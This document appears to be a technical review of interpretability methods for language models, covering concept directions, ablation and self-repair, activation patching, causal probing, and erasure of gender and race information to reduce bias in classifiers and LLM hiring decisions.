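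The class-mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the groups. Logistic regression instead finds the combination of coordinates that best predicts the label, so it can give less weight to a noisy coordinate or use one unrelated to the label to cancel noise. This can improve the predictions without bringing the direction any closer to the one the model uses.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses one direction to trace effects inside the model and another to measure how accurately the concept can be read. The first is the difference between class means, chosen because earlier work had found that it affects outputs more than the direction from logistic regression does. The second is the same difference corrected for covariance.

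In April 2026, an independent researcher compared class-mean and logistic regression directions for sycophancy in Llama 3. Both detected sycophancy well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on new data, and subtracting increasing amounts of either one steadily reduced it. Projecting out the class-mean direction also reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the logistic regression direction had no clear effect.

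To check for confounds, the researcher removed the main direction of variation within the classes and recalculated the class-mean difference. For sycophancy, the direction stayed the same, so this check found no sign of a confound. I suspect logistic regression failed because deleting its direction leaves part of the class difference in the activations, as explained earlier. Class means aren't always better, though, since for a different behavior in another model, the class-mean direction failed instead.

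The researcher proposes deletion as the necessity test missing from current practice. Under this test, a direction counts as causal if projecting it out changes the model's behavior, and as unused if it doesn't. The procedure doesn't include refitting a probe after the deletion, even though Jiang found that a single deletion usually leaves the concept readable.

The conflict is smaller if the claim is only about the direction. Deleting a particular direction can show whether that deletion reduces sycophancy, but not whether the model needs information about sycophancy. In the Llama 3 result, the logistic regression direction alone would have suggested that the model didn't use the concept, while the class-mean direction suggested that it did, for the same model and behavior.

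### Later layers that make up for the loss

The rest of the network can also offset a deletion, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how the score of the model's top answer changed.

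The experiment compared two effects of removing a layer's output. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the top answer's score, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when later layers can respond to the removal. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing one layer's output could also have disrupted the layers after it. At the middle layers where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score but now lowered it less.

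Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text when they replaced the output of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose when the head was removed.

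Some of this repair comes from normalization, in which the model divides the activation by a measure of its size before computing its output. If an activation has length 10 and the part along the deleted direction has length 6, the remaining part has length 8. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining part 25% larger than in an unedited run. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

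Self-repair can also come from components that normally counteract the deleted one. In GPT-2 small's name task, three heads do most of the copying of the correct name, and two later heads reduce the score of a name that the model is about to predict. When the three heads are removed, less of the name's signal reaches the two later heads, so they reduce its score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

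This looks like a response to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposing effect is there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value they would have for the opposite kind of statement (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of later units. Within this range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

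contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those 68, so these units opposed the main neurons' signal more strongly as it grew. A unit that switched on only after damage would instead stay constant and then change abruptly. The fitted lines also predicted results at intermediate values not used to fit them. The experiment covers only one task and one token position, so it isn't yet clear how general this explanation is.

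*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even when nothing has been deleted, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. This held in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2. Deleting a direction immediately after one layer might therefore remove something the next layer would have canceled anyway.

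Deleting random directions as a control doesn't correct for self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a deletion. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared deletions in an image model with disturbances of the same size, unrelated to what the deleted part had computed. The compensation depended on the content of the deletion, not its size. A random edit may therefore cause much less compensation than an edit to a real concept.

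Most of this evidence comes from deleting layers, heads or neurons. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens to individual features. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT recover much of the erased part-of-speech information. This suggests that models can also restore erased concepts, but the linear eraser may have left some of that information in place.

### Setting a direction to zero can steer the model

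Projecting out a direction makes its value zero for every input, but zero isn't always neutral. Suppose the value is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is 2, so setting it to 0 gives a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement does. The model might then call everything false, because the edit pushed its answers toward "false" as well as removing the difference between true and false statements.

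Ahmad and colleagues show that the usual ways of deleting a neuron have this problem. Setting its value to zero puts it at a different point on their scale for each pair of statements. Replacing its value with the dataset average is close to neutral overall, but not for every pair.

The same uncertainty affects Jalal-Kamali's result. If zero lies on the side where Llama simply answers the request, projecting out the direction would reduce clarifying questions partly by steering the model, just as subtracting the direction did. A fairer deletion would keep the average value μ·w, where μ is the mean activation with both groups weighted equally:

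h′ = h − ((h − μ)·w)w

This removes the variation along w without pushing every activation to one side. If the number of clarifying questions still fell by as much, the extra push toward zero wouldn't explain the result.

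## Replacing a concept instead of deleting it: causal mediation and activation patching

A researcher can replace a concept's value with a real one from another input instead of choosing a neutral value. They run the model on a second input where the concept is different, copy some of the activations into the first run, and check whether the output changes as it would if the input itself had changed.

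### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect on an outcome from its indirect effects through other variables, called mediators. For example, a drug may treat a disease directly but also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, it is a mediator, and the drug has an indirect effect through it.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", they measured

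y = P(he) / P(she)

With "nurse" in the prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" made the probabilities 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. For professions stereotyped as male, the ratio is inverted, so a value below 1 always means that the model favors the stereotype.

Let y(a, b) be the ratio when the prompt contains word a but the mediator has the value it would have for word b. The three effects are

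total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6. Vig and colleagues don't split this example into indirect and direct effects, so the values 0.21 and 8.7 below are invented. Suppose that giving one neuron its "man" value raises y for the nurse prompt from 0.14 to 0.21. Its indirect effect is then 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Suppose also that holding the neuron at its "nurse" value lowers y for the man prompt from 13.1 to 8.7. The direct effect is then 8.7/0.14 − 1 = 61.1.

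The direct and indirect effects add up to 61.6, but the total effect is 92.6. The sum matches the total only if the mediator changes y by the same amount in both prompts. This neuron multiplies y by 1.5 in both, which adds 0.07 in one and 4.4 in the other.

Vig and colleagues averaged the effects over 2,873 prompts with 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The indirect effects of the individual neurons added up to only 4.0. Changing all the neurons together gave the full 112.3, because this is the same as changing the word. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce each other, but some of the gap may come from using a ratio. If two neurons each double y, each has an effect of 1 alone, but together they have an effect of 3.

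The tests of attention heads used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25. Adding and multiplying effects this small give similar results, and the heads' separate effects added up to roughly their combined effect.

Replacing the attention patterns of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them. For neurons, 4% were enough. Many of the other heads and neurons reduce the effect, so a small group can match the total while the rest partly cancel each other out.

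The neuron experiment also changes more than gender. "Man" isn't an occupation, so the experiment's effects include losing the information that the person is a nurse.

### Activation patching in both directions

The way to measure an indirect effect is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

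1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

These steps take one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and restore it in a run on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). If the answer becomes "Paris", that activation is sufficient to produce it, given everything the two prompts have in common. The opposite patch puts a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer is no longer "Paris", the original activation was necessary for that answer.

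The two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose two components both carry the landmark's name. One model answers "Paris" if either component carries "Eiffel Tower", and another answers "Paris" only if both do. Otherwise, each model answers "Rome".

| Model | Restore one component in the Colosseum run | Corrupt one component in the Eiffel Tower run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | Paris: sufficient | Paris: not necessary |
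| Both components must agree | Rome: not sufficient | Rome: necessary |

A researcher who only corrupted components would miss both components in the first model, and one who only restored them would miss both in the second. Self-repair in later layers can also hide a component's role when it is corrupted.

The mediation formulas use both patches. Putting a "man" activation into the nurse run gives the indirect effect, and putting a "nurse" activation into the man run gives the total effect minus the direct effect.

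A patch can test only what differs between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so this pair can't show where the model represents those shared facts. Patching the final word's activation at the last layer also can't show where the model looked up the answer. That activation already determines the output, so copying it always produces "Paris".

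### Patching along a single direction

Replacing a whole activation changes everything that differs between the two runs. To change just one concept, a researcher can patch only along a unit direction v:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

This removes the activation's own extent along v, as erasure does, and then adds the source's.

Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a small network that takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs

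2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The first number, h₁, has no effect on it. The second, h₂, could have an effect but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation, because the source activation, (5, 0, 5), has a component of 5/√2 along v and the original, (1, 0, 1), has a component of 1/√2. The result is (3, 2, 1), so the network outputs 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch never changed h₃. The output changed because the patch added part of the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to h₂, which never varies in a normal run.

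This can happen along many directions in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then converts them to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. A single direction can combine one of these, along which the two inputs differ, with another that affects the output but along which activations hardly vary.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, using a name task in which a sentence mentions one person twice and another once, and the right answer is the name that appears once. The model must identify whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on this position signal and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They trained one direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it, so that patching along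 either one would make the model prefer the wrong name.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's average lead in logits and how often the prediction changed. A 100% reduction means the two names have equal logits on average. The "ignored part" of the MLP direction has no effect on the MLP's output. The ignored part of the residual stream direction has no effect on three attention heads that are important to this task.

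| Patch | Reduction in lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, entire activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, entire activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

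Patching the entire MLP activation copies all the position information in it, yet this made the model slightly more confident in the correct name (−8%). The 46.7% from the trained direction therefore can't be the MLP's normal contribution. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

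*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same results on the name task: the MLP direction changed about 4% of predictions, and the residual-stream direction changed 70%. Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of the method used to train these directions, disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what the results mean. They consider 4% a failure to find anything. They also point out that the lead in logits can shrink without changing the answer. For example, a drop in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves its lead. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the lead is still important, because a few components that each did this would together change the answer.

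The two groups also disagree about an experiment on GPT-2 XL, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer and probably wouldn't work for other pairs. That criticism doesn't apply to the name task, because its tests used new names and sentences.

Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network, which everyone accepts as genuine. Removing the ignored part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

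The calculation is correct, but its result depends on the vector's length. With the same procedure, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. If we first scale each shortened vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, both give 5, so neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction here. Scaling removes the loss completely in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger.

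Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Patching the entire MLP therefore provides better evidence than the small network does. The remaining alternative is that the MLP really contains two position signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that many MLPs contain such directions.

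### Swapping and deleting with the same classifiers

Changing "boy" to "boys" makes the subject of a sentence plural, but no edit can remove the subject's grammatical number. An activation without number may therefore not match any sentence the model could receive, and it isn't obvious how later layers should respond to it.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared edits that delete a concept with edits that swap its value. They gave BERT Wikipedia sentences similar to "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), which determines the verb's form. They were meant to leave the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") unchanged.

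The researchers measured the results with separate validation probes, trained on different sentences from those used to create the edits. They chose these sentences so that the subject's grammatical number was unrelated to the other noun's. On unedited activations, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction is to what a perfect edit would produce. Let δ be the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For a concept with two values,

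completeness of a swap = 1 − δ(prediction, 100% on the new value)

completeness of a deletion = 1 − 2δ(prediction, 50% on each value)

If the probe gives "plural" a 90% probability after a swap to plural, completeness is 0.9. If it gives one value a 70% probability after a deletion, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the prediction for the other concept:

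selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction after, prediction before) / largest possible δ

Suppose the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 60%. The distance is 0.2 and could have been at most 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

These are the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at the setting that gave it the highest reliability:

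| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | swap | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| INLP | delete | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | delete | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP. It removes their directions from the activation, then adds a component that puts the activation on the other value's side of each classifier's boundary. The gradient-based methods change the activation until an MLP probe predicts the other value. These methods were most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was most reliable in the last three layers.

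The gap between 1.00 and 0.33 is weaker evidence against deletion than it looks, because the validation probes were trained only on unedited activations. A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83%, whether or not that value was correct. If the probe gave "singular" a probability of 83% for every edited activation, the edit would have removed all the information the probe could use and would still score 0.33. This can easily happen, because once an edit removes a linear probe's direction, the probe's output depends only on its offset.

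Canby and colleagues recognize that erased activations differ from those the probes were trained on, and see this as a problem with deletion itself. They have a point, since BERT is also frozen and wasn't trained on such activations. But measuring how much information is left requires refitting a probe on the edited activations, which they didn't do. Some information probably survived. The deletion methods scored higher on completeness with linear validation probes than with MLP probes, which suggests that part of the signal was nonlinear. The experiment also didn't include LEACE or mean projection.

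AlterRep also had the largest effect on BERT's behavior. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero in most settings. Canby and colleagues take the larger effects of more reliable methods as support for their scores. But a perfect swap should make every answer wrong, while a perfect deletion should only make BERT guess, which would be right half the time if it guessed at random and about 70% of the time if it always chose the singular. The size of the drop therefore can't show that swaps work better than deletions.

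### Editing toward a chosen output

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) proposes HDMI, a method that edits activations without a probe. It moves an activation in the direction that most increases the lead of one possible next word over another, such as "are" over "is". In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights.

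The edit has to take both words into account. If the weights were (1, 1) for "are" and (3, 2) for "is", moving along (1, 1) would raise the score of "are" by 2 but the score of "is" by 5. A second version, LA-HDMI, looks several words ahead, so an edit now can make a chosen word more likely later in the text.

Khorasani and colleagues report that their method is more reliable than earlier ones on Canby and colleagues' measures, in Pythia 70M and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But the method selects its edit to produce a particular change in the output, so that change is not evidence that the model uses grammatical number. In the last layer, the method could turn "is" into "are" even in a model with no representation of number. The evidence has to come from the validation probes, which test whether an edit toward "are" also makes the subject look plural.

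### Comparing edits with real changes to the text

Another way to check an edit is to change the concept in the text itself and compare the effects. CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, does this with restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept at a time. The reference effect is

f(rewritten text) − f(original text)

where f is the model's output. According to Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, many popular explanation methods estimated this effect no better than a simple baseline that looks for another review with the desired value.

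CEBaB covers only four concepts, and a person who rewrites a text to change one concept may miss other things that would change with it. LIBERTy therefore generates its texts from an explicit causal model. The model sets the value of each concept, such as a patient's symptoms, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a template and an invented persona. To create the changed version, the researchers alter one concept, update everything that depends on it and keep the rest fixed, including the template and persona. The three datasets cover disease detection, job applications and workplace violence.

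Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on disease detection, where a symptom can be absent. They estimated a symptom's effect as the change in the model's prediction when LEACE erased the symptom from the model's activations. They consider erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, because changing one of these replaces one value with another.

The table gives results for the disease dataset. The error combines three measures of the distance between the estimated and reference effects. The last column shows how often a method ranks two effects in the right order, which guessing would do about 50% of the time. The LEACE figures cover three models and the others cover five, so small differences mean little.

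| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar texts, using a model trained on the same task | 0.36 | 75% |
| Find similar texts, using a general-purpose text model | 0.46 | 69% |
| Erase the symptom with LEACE | 0.65 | 46% |
| Ask a language model to rewrite the text | 0.67 | 36% |

LEACE did better at identifying which symptoms matter across the whole dataset. For one model, DeBERTa, LEACE's top three included dizziness and light sensitivity, two of the three symptoms with the largest real effects.

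Part of LEACE's error may arise because it replaces a concept with its average value instead of with its absence. Suppose a model's score is 1 if a patient has headaches and 0 otherwise, and half the patients have them. LEACE moves every patient's score to the average, 0.5. Erasing headaches therefore lowers a headache patient's score by 0.5, while removing the headaches from the text lowers it by 1. If 90% of patients had headaches, erasure would lower the score by only 0.1. Even a perfect eraser could therefore get both the sizes and the order of the effects wrong.

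The choice of reference also affects how other methods rank. In earlier research on CEBaB, rewrites by a language model did better than searching for similar texts, but on LIBERTy they did worse. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, which scores well on CEBaB.

### When to swap and when to delete

Swapping a concept tests a more specific prediction than deleting it. If BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb, changing "boy" to plural in its activations should lead it to choose "lock" instead of "locks". General damage to the activations could push BERT toward guessing, but it is very unlikely to produce the wrong form almost every time. Deleting the number should only make BERT guess, so deletion experiments need controls to rule out damage. Researchers can also patch whole activations to find where a model uses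 a concept without having to find a direction for it first, although they need pairs of inputs that differ in little else.

But a swap doesn't remove any information. If an edit makes every singular subject plural and every plural subject singular, a refitted probe can learn the reversed labels. Completeness can therefore be 1.00 while the subject's original number is still fully readable from the activations. For the same reason, a swap can't show how the model would behave without the concept. Erasure can test this, and it needs only labeled examples, not matched pairs.

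This matters when the aim is to change a model, not just understand it. If a hiring model favors men, swapping gender in its activations could show that it uses gender there, but the edited model would then favor women. To make the activations the same for both groups, the edit has to give everyone the same value along the gender direction, such as the average.

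## Gender and race: does hiding the attribute remove the bias?

Even if an edit gives every applicant the same value along a model's gender direction, men's and women's applications still differ in other ways. A decision maker that can't see an attribute can still treat groups differently through proxies, which are other properties correlated with it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, all equally qualified, and 40 of the men but only 10 of the women mention a chess club. An employer who doesn't know anyone's gender but interviews exactly the applicants who mention one will interview 40% of the men and 10% of the women.

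### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested whether deleting the obvious signs of gender removes the bias. Their dataset, which several of the erasure experiments above also use, contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text, then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" and trained the classifiers again.

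After the deletion, new classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text. Their accuracies were 65.5% and 68.2%, against 50% for guessing, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. Because of this balance, occupation itself couldn't reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to an orchestra audition behind a curtain, where the judges can still hear the candidates' shoes.

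To measure unfairness, they used the gap in true positive rates. For occupation y,

gap = P(classifier predicts y | woman in occupation y) − P(classifier predicts y | man in occupation y)

With names and pronouns included, the paper's simplest classifier recognized 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognized, so a recruiter who relied on it would make the imbalance worse.

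Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy. But the classifiers still tended to do worse for women in occupations with few women. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. A neural network trained without the gender words also gave more weight to remaining clues, such as the word "women".

Current language models can use proxies too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized resumes in a Singaporean setting. The languages a candidate spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Resumes with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those with cues associated with Malay and Indian women.

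### Word vectors that stayed clustered by gender

Researchers found the same problem inside models before erasers such as LEACE existed. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to debias word vectors. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then projected it out of the vector for every word that isn't gendered by definition. They measured a word's bias by how far its vector extended along that direction, so by their own measure the method removed all the bias from those words.

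In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that the words still grouped by gender after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased words in the original vectors, such as "rookie", and the 500 most female-biased, such as "petite", and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table includes a second method, which trains vectors so that most gender information goes into one coordinate and then drops that coordinate. The figures in parentheses are for ordinary vectors.

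| Test | Gender direction projected out | Gender coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original bias | 92.5% (99.9%) | 85.6% (100%) |
| Classifier predicts the words' original bias | 88.9% (98.3%) | 96.5% (98.7%) |

The clusters remain because removing one direction hardly changes how similar two words are. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. Removing that direction subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from their dot product, and after rescaling the vectors to length 1, their similarity is still 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

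These tests measure the information in the vectors, but not how it affects a model's decisions. Gonen and Goldberg argue, plausibly, that a resume classifier trained on such vectors would have plenty of opportunity to favor men, but they didn't train one. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing gender bias in an LSTM language model's input word vectors changed bias in a later task. It warns that debiasing a representation can work only if the representation influences the behavior. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) examines the link in the other direction, by studying what debiasing does to the representations.

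### Erasing gender from the biographies

*LEACE* measures both how well gender is hidden and how much bias remains. The researchers took BERT's last-layer summary of each biography, linearly erased gender from it, and used logistic regression to predict the profession. They combined the gaps for all 28 professions into one number, their root mean square.

| Activations and classifier | Profession accuracy | Combined gap |
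|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, classifier not retrained | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure cut the gap by 58% with the classifier unchanged. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations reversed about two-thirds of that reduction, leaving the gap only 20% below its original size.

The activations are identical in the last two rows, so a linear probe for gender does equally badly on both, but the gap nearly doubled. Linear guardedness alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the gap, which also depends on the classifier that uses the activations.

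One reason is that the two measures compare different people. Linear guardedness equalizes average scores across all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are surgeons. A classifier gives nurses a score of 1 and surgeons a score of 0, plus or minus 0.3 of random noise. It labels anyone who scores above 0.5 as a nurse. This classifier is always right and has no gap.

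But the classifier's average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, and linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. If gender has its own coordinate in the activation, LEACE equalizes them by lowering every woman's score by 0.3 and raising every man's by 0.3. Female nurses now score 1.0 or 0.4, so the classifier misses half of them. Male nurses score 1.6 or 1.0, so it identifies all of them. Hiding gender has created a gap of 50 percentage points in favor of men, the minority in the profession.

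Real classifiers usually start with a gap that favors the majority, so a push in the other direction can cancel some of it. This may partly explain why the gap fell to 0.084. The equation for conditional leakage implies that the more sharply a retrained score separates the professions, the further apart men's and women's scores within a profession have to move. The rebound could mean that the new classifier again relies on proxies for gender, or that it now favors the minority in some professions.

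The combined gap can't be used to distinguish these explanations because squaring removes the sign. The correlation between the gap and the share of women would help, but *LEACE* reports it only before erasure (0.867) and after erasure (0.392), not after retraining.

The relevant gap is 0.084 for someone who erases gender and keeps using the same classifier. A company that shares activations with gender erased should expect a gap closer to 0.158 if its customers train their own classifiers on them.

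Erasers like LEACE also need a gender label for every biography used to fit them, and organizations often don't have such labels or can't legally use them. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use people's written self-descriptions as a proxy. Their method, H-SAL, finds the directions in a model's activations that covary most with a representation of these descriptions, and projects out those directions. In predicting how helpful Stack Exchange answers are, this sometimes reduced group differences more than erasure with explicit labels did, though it may have lowered accuracy somewhat. H-SAL relies on the self-descriptions covarying with the same parts of the activations as the attribute does, which isn't guaranteed.

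### Hiring decisions by language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited language models' activations while the models screened job applicants. Their main test used 111 real IT resumes. They gave each resume names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same resumes.

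Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, these instructions appeared to work. The race gap was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models (Mistral Small 24B and three versions of Google's Gemma).

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With information about Meta, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single instruction.

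The gaps always favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity-related language from Meta's description didn't change this. Other studies find different patterns, as the Singaporean results show. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that language models favor Black and female candidates, but penalize disabled ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) links gender bias to words in the job advertisement that suggest either assertiveness or concern for others.

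Asking a model to reason before it answered removed the gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet received the same resume under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her experience in government IT would transfer, and rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

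### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks got the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, not from the resumes. For each attribute and layer, let m₊ and m₋ be the two groups' mean activations over all token positions, and σ the standard deviation of each coordinate. The edit is

u = (m₊ − m₋)/σ, scaled to length 1

b = (m₊·u + m₋·u)/2

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

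This edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups instead of to zero, like the fairer deletion suggested earlier for the clarifying questions. The model runs with the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and token. In early tests, setting the value to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In the realistic settings, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the gap on anonymized resumes that gave only a college affiliation, where models had favored candidates affiliated with the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those affiliated with Georgetown and Emory. The edit worked here even though the researchers had fitted it to scenarios that didn't involve colleges, which is good evidence that the models' inferences from names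 and from colleges use similar directions.

The table shows the side effects, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns give the share of candidates the model would interview.

| Model | MMLU | Interviews, simple prompts | Interviews, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
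| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to bias correction, but bias correction can't explain all of them. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups changes the overall rate by at most 6 points, if the new rate lies between the old ones. Even if race and gender each had a 12-point gap and the effects added up, raising everyone to the most favored group's rate would add only 12 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient for some other reason.

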